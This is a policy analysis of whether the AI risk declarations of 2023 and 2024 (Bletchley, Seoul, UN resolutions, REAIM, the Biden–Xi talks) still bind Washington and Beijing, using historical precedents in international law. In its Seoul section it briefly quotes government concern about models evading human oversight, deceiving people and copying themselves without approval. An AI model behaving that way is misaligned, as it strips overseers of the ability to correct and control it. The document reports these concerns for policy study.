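# Do the AI risk commitments of 2023 and 2024 still stand? Washington, Beijing and the US policy change of 2025

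## What a non-binding commitment is and how one ends

In November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China both joined it. It is one of several texts from 2023 and 2024 in which governments named dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One of those dangers is control risk, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its makers or users and people cannot stop or correct it. The texts are political commitments, which are promises that governments make to one another and ought to keep, but that do not bind them under international law.

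In 2025 a new US administration under President Donald Trump dropped the language of AI safety on which the Bletchley Declaration rests. The UK government's online copy, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), still includes the United States among the "countries represented". This is weak evidence that the US commitment still stands. The list is a record of November 2023, and the only later change noted beneath it is the addition of New Zealand in October 2024. The declaration has no clause on leaving, so a country's name would stay on it even if its government no longer agreed with any of the text. Whether the US commitment still stands depends on what kind of promise it was, who could end it, and what an ending would look like.

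### How the United States makes treaties and political commitments

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a state that breaks one is legally responsible to the others. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement as one between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern, so the rules on compliance and responsibility for breach do not apply.

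Washington also makes binding agreements and political commitments differently. Under Article II of the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. Presidents can avoid that vote by making executive agreements, which are just as binding. Most of these rest on a statute and some on an earlier treaty. A narrow group, called sole executive agreements, rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as recognising a foreign government or settling claims. A political commitment needs no statute, earlier treaty or vote, and the executive branch maintains that it can make one on practically any subject.

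That freedom has become more attractive as treaties have become harder to pass. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 treaties a year sent to the Senate under President Clinton and about five under President Obama; President Biden had sent three in all by the end of 2022. Executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Non-binding agreements grew in the same period, though nobody kept a central record of them. Bradley and colleagues built two databases with more than three thousand entries, partly from freedom-of-information requests to over twenty federal agencies. They concluded that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations were non-binding. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

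Negotiators may choose a binding text because they want a promise that is directly enforceable, according to *Nonbinding International Agreements*, slides that Hathaway, one of the three professors, prepared for the Council of Europe. Breaking a binding promise can also bring reputational costs and reciprocal penalties, even where no court is likely to act. But much of international law depends on reputation and reciprocity, as Bradley and colleagues point out, so non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do while they last.

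Treaties and political commitments differ more sharply in how a state leaves them. A state that wants to leave a treaty has to follow the treaty's own exit clause or the general law of treaties, and it remains bound until the withdrawal takes effect. The Constitution does not specify who may take the United States out of a treaty, and presidents have done it without the Senate. A political commitment does not raise that question, because one president makes it on executive authority and the next can drop it on the same authority. The president needs to give no notice or reasons, and can drop it in a speech or by not mentioning it again. Some agencies have also made non-binding agreements without the State Department's knowledge, and an agency can let such an agreement lapse in the same way.

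### The duty to report to Congress since 2023

Since 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress the binding agreements it makes outside the treaty process. State Department regulations excluded non-binding commitments from this requirement (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the 1972 framework "highly-limited and long-outdated".

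A December 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act took effect in September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, describes it as part of the most sweeping transparency reform in this field for fifty years. Each month the State Department must now send Congress the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and the legal authority for it. It must also publish these texts at least every 120 days, with some exceptions. An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. Anything that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies is exempt, which may include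 promises about military AI.

*Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), Part 181 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the State Department's detailed rules. The signs that a text is significant include its importance to relations with another country, a new commitment for the whole nation, and public interest. By those criteria, a declaration about catastrophic risk that China also joined looks reportable. But the rules largely exempt two groups of documents if the public can read them within 30 days: texts from the regular work of the United Nations, the G20 and similar groupings, and general outcomes of meetings between senior officials. That exception probably covers a summit declaration that governments publish on the day and a joint statement after talks between two presidents.

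The monthly lists cover instruments that agencies have finalised or that have become operative. They have no heading for promises that the executive branch has stopped keeping, which also makes it harder to trace the end of a commitment.

### "Void" and "precedent"

The earlier AI texts are political commitments, which have no legal force, so the change of government in Washington could not make them void. A government can disown such a commitment or stop acting on it. In treaty law, a void instrument is one that lacks legal force because of a defect. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, extended the idea to solemn promises by a single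 state in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Even a treaty does not become void when a state changes its policy and withdraws.

The Commission is now drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements, and its drafters have been careful to avoid treaty vocabulary. Fife (2026) presented the first five conclusions to the Commission that June as chair of its drafting committee, in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. They use "participants" instead of the treaty term "parties", and "adoption" instead of "conclusion".

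A declaration on AI can serve as a "precedent" in two senses. Neither obliges a government to accept the next declaration in the way that an earlier ruling in a common-law court can oblige a later judge to decide the same way. The first sense is agreed language, wording that governments have accepted once and that negotiators reuse in later texts. A diplomat who wants a phrase about human oversight in a new resolution can point to an earlier one that used it, and a colleague who objects then has to explain what has changed. The second is a record of what a state once accepted, which allies and rivals can quote back at it.

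A state can join a consensus without taking on a legal obligation, as a case about Bolivia's lost coastline shows. Bolivia argued that Chile had a legal duty to negotiate over access to the Pacific, and relied in part on eleven resolutions of the Organization of American States. Chile had voted for none of them, but it had let three pass by consensus, without a vote, while putting its own views on the record. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), joining a consensus of that kind did not mean that Chile had accepted a legal obligation.

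A declaration can become law over time if other states repeat it. The Commission gives the example of President Truman's 1945 proclamation of American rights over the continental shelf. Other states responded with similar claims, which made the doctrine law, and by 1958 it was also in a Geneva convention. This process has barely started for AI. Governments have mostly repeated one another's phrases without accepting legal duties based on them.

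### Could the texts bind after all?

A lawyer arguing that the United States is still bound would start with intention. Under the 2026 draft conclusions, a sentence in an agreement saying that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question, but the Bletchley text has no such sentence. Fife reported that some of the drafters insisted that nobody should read a missing disclaimer as a sign of binding force. Without a disclaimer, one has to weigh the wording, the circumstances and the later conduct together.

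US regulations cite a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of language too vague to bind, and the Helsinki Final Act, the East–West accord of 1975, as an example of a document with political but no legal weight. At Bletchley the governments resolved "to intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to act "as appropriate". That wording is much closer to the vague promise in the regulations than to a duty whose breach anyone could identify.

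A state can also bind itself without an agreement, through its own statements. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, France told New Zealand in a note of June 1974 that the coming round of tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. In July the French president told a press conference that it would be the last, without that qualification. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed, when someone pointed it out, that the qualification was missing.

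The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state's public statement binds it if the state intends to be bound, even if other states neither accept the statement nor give anything in return. Australia's attorney-general had thought that France's statements fell well short of a commitment. By nine votes to six, the Court found that France had undertaken an obligation and that Australia's claim therefore no longer had any object, according to the Court's summary, *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*.

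Two of the Court's conditions, which the International Law Commission restated in 2006, make it hard to treat Bletchley, or a later statement by an American president, as binding in the same way. The promise must be in clear and specific terms, and if its scope is in doubt, readers must interpret it narrowly, with particular caution if it has no specific addressee. France named one activity and said that it would stop, whereas a resolve to cooperate on AI risk does not specify any activity to stop or start. A statement by two presidents on a single decision, such as who may order the use of nuclear weapons, is closer to the French promise, because the subject is narrow and heads of state can bind their countries by what they say. It still falls short if the presidents only affirm that a principle matters and do not undertake to follow it.

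Chile's case is the better guide to how judges would treat such language. Over the decades Chile had declared itself "willing to seek" an outlet to the sea for Bolivia. The Court read this as a statement of willingness, not an undertaking, by twelve votes to three. Judge Robinson, dissenting, argued that an expression of willingness can become an obligation if the context reveals an intention to be bound. Such language could therefore bind a state in principle, but that would take far better evidence of intent than any of the AI declarations supplies.

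The remaining legal argument is estoppel, the rule that a state may not go back on a representation if another state has relied on it and suffered for it, or if the first state has gained by that reliance. Bolivia lost on this point too, because it could not show that it had changed its position in reliance on Chile's statements. To use the rule against Washington, another government would have to show similar reliance. It might show, for instance, that it had held back its own AI programme because the United States had promised to cooperate on safety, though the Bletchley text did not require any such sacrifice.

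The Commission notes that a series of declarations to the same effect can bind a state even if no single one would, and cites France as an example. The Court told Bolivia that legal grounds that fail individually cannot succeed together. These positions are compatible because France's statements all concerned one specific act and together revealed an intention to be bound, whereas Chile's showed a long record of willingness to talk. The AI texts of 2023 and 2024 resemble Chile's statements.

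Even if one of these commitments were found to be binding, it would not necessarily be permanent. Under the Commission's principles, a state may revoke a binding declaration as long as it does not do so arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A court is also unlikely to hear a dispute over this, because neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

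### Four checks and three outcomes

With the law out of the way, what is left is evidence of how governments behave. Four checks bring out most of it.

1. Has the government withdrawn in words? The clearest evidence is an official statement that names the text or the promise and rejects it. Contempt for the vocabulary of a text is weaker, because a government can dislike the phrase "AI safety" and still test models for dangerous abilities. A president or foreign minister also counts for more than a junior official.
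2. Does it still do what it undertook to do? Meetings, joint research, model testing and working channels between officials are all evidence. They need reading with care, since a government may carry on with an activity for reasons of its own and no longer connect it with the promise.
3. Does it accept the same wording in new texts? A yes vote at the United Nations is better evidence than silence during a consensus. A no vote has to be read together with the explanation of vote, the formal statement in which a state sets out why it voted as it did or what it does not accept, because the objection may be to a different paragraph.
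4. Do the other parties still hold it to the text? Reputation and reciprocity are the only means of enforcement, and they work only if somebody complains. When no other government cites a promise any longer, ignoring it costs nothing.

The answers lead to one of three descriptions. Suppose the leaders of two invented countries, Norland and Sudmark, promised in a joint statement to warn each other before launching large rockets, and Norland has since elected a new president.

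If the new president announces that Norland no longer holds to the promise, Norland has repudiated it. A government that breaks a commitment without such an announcement has not repudiated it.

If the warnings stop without any announcement from Norland, and neither country's officials mention the statement for two years, the commitment is dormant. No one has withdrawn it, and it can be revived quickly, but no one cites it or acts on it.

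If the new president meets Sudmark's leader and the two declare that each will give notice of large launches, they renew the commitment even if neither mentions the earlier statement, because renewal means that the present government has restated the substance. They may leave out the old text from pride or because they don't want to credit a predecessor.

Real cases will be messier than Norland's. One declaration can contain several promises, some of which may still stand when others don't, so each description applies to a particular promise and not always to the whole document. In Washington, the party in power changed after these texts were written and before they were tested. The same leadership has been in office in Beijing throughout, so the useful evidence there is whether officials still cite the commitments they themselves accepted.

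## What changes of president did to earlier US political commitments

Three earlier US political commitments, on nuclear war, commercial hacking and Iran's nuclear programme, fared very differently when a new president took office. They are examples of what can happen to such commitments, but three well-documented cases are not a representative sample, so they can't establish how often each outcome occurs.

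### The 1985 sentence on nuclear war

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 without a draft of a final statement. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington, Gorbachev wanted Reagan to reaffirm SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States had never ratified. He also wanted a return to the stricter reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which would have ruled out Reagan's planned missile shield. He got neither, but the two sides issued a joint statement, available on the Reagan Library's website, in which they agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised not to seek military superiority.

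The two leaders reaffirmed the sentence at their 1988 Moscow summit, according to the abridged text on the educational site Alpha History. It then went largely unused for three decades. In October 2018, before a visit by Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, Russia sent Washington a draft declaration with almost the same words. Washington did not answer, according to Russian press reports cited in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ignored Russia's Nuclear War Prevention Pact* (2019). A US embassy spokeswoman said only that Washington keeps to arms control with partners who honour their commitments.

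In June 2019 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in Moscow that the Americans were considering the proposal, the state agency TASS reported. A year later he complained that they had refused for two years to reaffirm the principle and were trying to weaken its wording, according to Interfax's *Russia able to ensure its security if New START Treaty isn't extended*. Lavrov had an interest in making Washington look bad, but the embassy's reply fits his account. The spokeswoman neither repeated the principle nor rejected it, so the American commitment was dormant.

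Five months after taking office, President Joe Biden revived the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, reaffirming it with President Vladimir Putin in the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021) set out the case against doing so. In 1985 the sentence was about an all-out war between two superpowers. Critics feared that ruling out nuclear use in a regional conflict would weaken deterrence of large conventional attacks, or even cyberattacks, and some asked whether the United States would have to change its war plans or forces. The Research Service thought Biden could reissue the sentence without changing the US nuclear posture. Reagan's other promise, not to seek military superiority, would have been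 harder to reconcile with existing plans, and Biden and Putin left it out.

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), jointly affirmed the sentence. Moniz and Nunn (2022) pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* that the five had never done so together before. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the European Union has since accused Moscow of making nuclear threats, but none of the five withdrew the sentence. China and Russia quoted it in May 2025, when they reaffirmed the 2022 text and urged all five to keep to it in practice. Their statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), also attacks Trump's "Golden Dome" missile-defence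 plan.

Few observers expected the second Trump administration to join in. In March 2026, Thomas Countryman, a former US arms control official, wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that he suspected the five could not agree even on this brief statement, because each would insist on explanatory text that diluted it. The conference ended without agreement in May, but its last draft still contained the sentence, and the US delegate said Washington had been prepared to join a consensus on that draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the text by then no longer included an early reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons.

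The sentence appears again in the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin adopted in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to The New Indian Express' *'Nuclear war cannot be won, must never be fought'* (2026). Countryman was not entirely wrong, since Britain and France took no part. But Trump, whose first administration did not answer the Russian draft, has now renewed the commitment himself.

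It is much harder to say whether anyone acts on the sentence, because it does not require a state to dismantle, count or inspect anything. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Countryman thought that Washington meant to enlarge its arsenal, which a government can do while still repeating the sentence.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

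During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed on five points on cybersecurity. The central one was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property in order to give companies a competitive advantage. This did not cover spying for a government's own purposes. The other points covered help with investigations, norms for how states behave in cyberspace, a high-level dialogue and contact between law enforcement agencies.

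Trump and Xi set up four new dialogues at their first meeting, in April 2017. Attorney General Jeff Sessions met Guo Shengkun, the Chinese minister who had led China's side in the talks under Obama, for one of them that October. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) repeats all five points of the earlier consensus, commits both sides to go on implementing them, and records that the documents from three earlier rounds "remain valid". The department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) had credited the consensus to Xi and Obama by name, but the 2017 summary credits it to "the Chinese and American Presidents" without naming Obama.

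Chinese state media also reported the restatement. In *Cybersecurity talks ramp up, show promise*, Zhao (2017) wrote in the state-run China Daily that both sides had pledged to implement the entire consensus. But some points were weaker than others. The main forum for cyber norms was a group of government experts at the UN, which had issued consensus reports in 2013 and 2015. In *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (2017), the Council on Foreign Relations asked what would follow that group's "apparent collapse".

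The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had dropped sharply, but it dated the drop from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. The causes it pointed to included Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found, so part of the drop may have been better concealment.

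By late 2018 US officials were saying that the promise had failed. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said publicly that China was violating it. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. The secretaries of state and homeland security said they were concerned that it broke Xi's commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. Most likely, detected theft fell for a few years and then picked up again, probably carried out by intelligence officers instead of soldiers, and the promise was probably one of several causes of the fall.

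Washington accused Beijing of breaking the 2015 promise but did not withdraw its own commitment. Without that promise, US officials could have called the hacking a crime, but not a breach of a commitment by Xi.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The third commitment was far more detailed. On 14 July 2015 Iran, six powers and the European Union completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which restricted Iran's uranium enrichment and gave international inspectors access, in return for sanctions relief. For fifteen years Iran was to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Iran also reaffirmed that it would never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". That autumn, the State Department told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments and that nobody had signed it.

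A president who disliked the Iran nuclear deal could not simply stop mentioning it, because sanctions stayed off only if he renewed waivers every few months, and Congress had added its own certification requirement. In October 2017 Trump refused to certify the deal, saying it was not in the national interest, and in January 2018 he threatened to pull out, according to ASIL (2018), the American Society of International Law. On 8 May he announced in a televised speech "that the United States will withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal", the Daily Maverick reported. A White House fact sheet confirmed that he was ending US participation and bringing back the sanctions. This was a very clear repudiation, because a head of state had named the text, rejected it and reversed the conduct it called for.

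The other parties to the Iran nuclear deal did not withdraw when Trump did. According to Illinois Public Media's *Trump*, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said his government would try to continue the deal with the remaining powers, but that its atomic agency was ready to restart nuclear activities if that failed. A year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in stages.

In August 2020 the Trump administration, which had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, told the UN Security Council that the United States could still trigger the return of UN sanctions because the Council's 2015 resolution on the deal listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected. That old list was weak evidence of a continuing US commitment, as is the list of participants under the Bletchley Declaration now.

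Some of the wording of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal has outlasted the deal. The last draft at the May 2026 Nonproliferation Treaty conference said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", using the same three verbs as the 2015 text. The line was in brackets, which meant it was disputed, but the US delegation was willing to accept the draft. The dispute over Iran still prevented the document's adoption. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in the group's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) that Trump's withdrawal from the deal in 2018 had complicated that dispute.

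### Why the outcomes differed

| | Nuclear war (1985) | Commercial hacking (2015) | Iran deal (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn in words? | No | No, though Washington alleged a breach by Beijing | Yes, by Trump in May 2018 |
| Acted on? | Hard to test, as it requires no specific act | Talks went on in 2017; the record on theft is mixed | US sanctions returned |
| Same wording in new texts? | 2021, 2022 and 2026 | October 2017 | One line, in a failed draft of 2026 |
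| Did others hold the US to it? | Russia from 2018, and China with Russia in 2025 | China restated it in 2017 | The remaining parties, after 2018 |
| Result | Dormant, then renewed | Renewed, then in dispute | Repudiated |

Whether a promise survives a change of president depends a good deal on how much it requires of the United States. The 1985 sentence requires almost nothing. The hacking promise also required little of Washington, because US officials had long maintained that they did not steal secrets for American companies, so nearly all of the restraint fell on China. The Iran deal required the United States to hold back sanctions that Trump wanted to use. Party matters less than one might expect, since Trump kept one of Obama's promises and withdrew from another within eight months.

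How much a promise requires of a government also affects whether the government ends it publicly or without saying so. Because of the waivers, Trump had to decide about Iran repeatedly and in public. His first administration did not have to answer Russia's draft, so it could ignore the matter without stating its view of the principle.

In May 2026, Trump acted against an earlier US assurance about Taiwan and belittled it, but did not quite withdraw it. The second of Reagan's Six Assurances of 1982, which are also non-binding, was that the United States "did not agree to consult" Beijing on arms sales to the island (Newsday, 2026). After discussing those sales with Xi, Trump said that 1982 was "a big, far distance away" (The Washington Times, 2026). The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had insisted that Taiwan policy was unchanged, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control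 in China* (Davenport, 2026).

Pressure from other governments to keep earlier US commitments had mixed results. Russia spent more than two years asking Washington to reaffirm the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, and succeeded once a willing president took office. After Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Europeans kept to it and Iran stayed within its limits for about a year, but none of them could bring him back. Citing an old text seems to help when restating it demands little of the new government, and to achieve little when that government sees a real disadvantage in complying. If so, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons should be among the easier AI commitments to revive. Promises of joint work on AI safety need staff and money every year, so a government can end them by leaving them out of a budget.

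## The AI texts of 2023 and 2024 and who joined them

The United States joined all of the eleven most relevant international AI texts from 2023 and 2024, and China joined six. Ten of the texts are political commitments without legal force, and one is a treaty.

Few of the six shared texts deal with control, and the term doesn't have the same meaning in all of them. Control risk is a danger from the AI system itself. Human control is the principle that people, not AI, make a decision or can override it. A government can accept that principle for nuclear weapons without accepting that advanced AI might escape its makers' control.

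### Bletchley, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the six in which China accepted language on control risk. In the text on the UK government's website, the governments say that substantial risks from frontier AI come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They add that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They also encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

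The declaration contains nothing else about losing control of AI. It doesn't describe how that might happen, and no government promises in it to prevent it. It mentions deceptive content that AI might generate, but not systems that deceive the people overseeing them or copy themselves. A government could accept the wording that the risks "may arise" even if it thought them remote. Beijing and Washington both accepted the phrase, but that doesn't show that either was seriously worried about losing control of AI in 2023.

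Under the text, companies have the heaviest responsibility, which is to test their most powerful systems for safety. Governments kept a good deal of freedom for themselves by recognising that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and that policies may differ with national circumstances. An administration that wanted very light rules for AI companies could cite that passage in its defence.

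The hosts emphasized China's presence. In its announcement, the UK government (2023) singled out the United States and China among the "leading AI nations" that had reached agreement.

### The first UN resolution, March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, number 78/265. The United States drafted it and negotiated it for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution*). The draft of 11 March, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), does not list China as a sponsor, but China had joined the 123 co-sponsors by the day of adoption, according to the Associated Press report *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (ABC News).

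The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". That overstates the support most of them showed, since a government may have stayed silent only because it thought an objection was not worth the trouble. China's co-sponsorship is better evidence of support, because it was voluntary.

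The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain" and is mainly about economic development. The dangers it lists include discrimination, false information, accidents and malicious use. On control of AI, it goes no further than "promoting human oversight" of automated decisions, for example by letting people have a decision reviewed, deal with a human instead, or obtain redress. This would help someone whose benefits a computer had wrongly stopped, but it does not address systems that their own developers cannot correct.

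The Assembly also encouraged states to test AI systems for risks before deployment and to share information about advanced ones. Its firmest language called on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process towards a treaty.

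### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in the Bletchley series on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video on the first day and issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The United States joined it, but China did not. The leaders backed creating AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. They also annexed a statement of intent on scientific cooperation between the institutes. They wrote nothing about losing control of AI.

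As at Bletchley, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. China's absence from the leaders' declaration therefore does not show that it refused to join.

The ministers met in person on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, and China attended. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most specific language on control risk in any of the eleven texts. Ministers from 27 countries, with the European Union, recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. They also acknowledged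 the need to prevent the "misalignment" of highly autonomous systems.

The ministers set themselves a task with a target date, which governments had hardly done at Bletchley. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless someone reduced them. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

China did not join the ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories, but says that it "participated in-person" and that the British hosts look forward to working with it further. A Japanese government summary lists China among the governments that attended but not among those that adopted the text. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks and did not sign.

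None of these accounts gives a reason for China's absence from the Seoul list. Beijing may have objected to the language on evading oversight or to another paragraph, such as the one on external testing of models, or it may have had no particular objection. Brazil and Ireland had joined at Bletchley and are also missing from the Seoul list, and nobody took that as a rejection of AI safety. The 16 companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments on the first day came from several parts of the world, including China.

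The language on control risk became much more exact between Bletchley and Seoul, but only in a text that China had not joined. American officials had accepted that AI might deceive people and copy itself without permission, while Chinese officials had accepted only "issues of control".

### The Chinese resolution and the Global Digital Compact

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, again without a vote. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. Its subject is capacity-building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to use AI. The resolution contains no wording on control or human oversight, and it excludes military uses even more explicitly than the American text did.

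The Chinese resolution reuses agreed language from the American one. It reaffirms the American resolution by number, adopts the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and repeats almost word for word the list of stages in an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". It omits the clause on human oversight, but this is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, since the clause had little relevance to a resolution about training and funding.

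China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. He also used the text, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", to criticize American policy, telling reporters that a proposed US Treasury rule restricting investment in Chinese AI did not foster such an environment. Beijing evidently valued such a text partly because it could use it in arguments about trade and technology.

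The Seoul declaration and the Chinese resolution both referred to the coming Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital technology in general. The General Assembly adopted the compact by consensus in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, after setting aside a late Russian attempt to amend the Pact. Washington and Beijing both joined the consensus. The compact calls for human oversight of new technologies in general terms but doesn't describe how people might lose control of AI. Governments also agreed in it to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, while neither of the two resolutions required new UN bodies on AI.

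### Texts on military AI

Both UN resolutions leave out military AI. Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that Thomas-Greenfield, introducing the American one, said she hoped the way governments had negotiated it would be a model for talks on military uses. A separate series of meetings was already under way by then.

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action", which DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes as modest and not legally binding. The governments supported human oversight of military AI but did not reserve any particular decision for people.

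The United States used the same summit to present its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Washington had drafted the non-binding text alone and then looked for supporters. By the autumn of 2024, 54 countries supported it, but China did not. Under the November 2023 version, which other governments endorsed, states should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a military AI system and disengage or switch it off. This resembles the problem of control risk, but on the scale of a single weapon or command system. The first version also included a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the revised one did not.

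That idea returned at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, where governments adopted a "Blueprint for Action". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report, describes it as a non-binding declaration that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes, in slightly shortened form, the participants' promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. Sixty-one countries signed, including the United States, but China and about thirty others did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

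China had endorsed the vague military text of 2023 and declined the more specific one of 2024. The nuclear passage may be the reason, because "all actions" covers much more than the order to fire. China may also have disliked the forum. In July Fu had told reporters that the world needed to reduce the risks of military AI and that China broadly supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Fu also described the UN as the most representative body for governing AI in general. The REAIM summits were held outside the UN, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

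### From Woodside to Geneva

Two months after declining the Blueprint, China agreed to a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons at a bilateral meeting with the United States. The process began in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. They noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety, and their officials were to hold talks on the subject.

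Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department as heads of the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the main planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's North American department, chaired the meeting with Chhabra and Center. The statement lists no defence ministry from either country, although its list may not be complete.

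Each government published its own account afterwards. Washington called the discussions "candid and constructive", and Beijing used similar words, according to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Both accounts also recorded complaints. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", the Associated Press wrote in the Star Tribune under the same title. Among these restrictions, Beijing complained most often about export controls on advanced chips.

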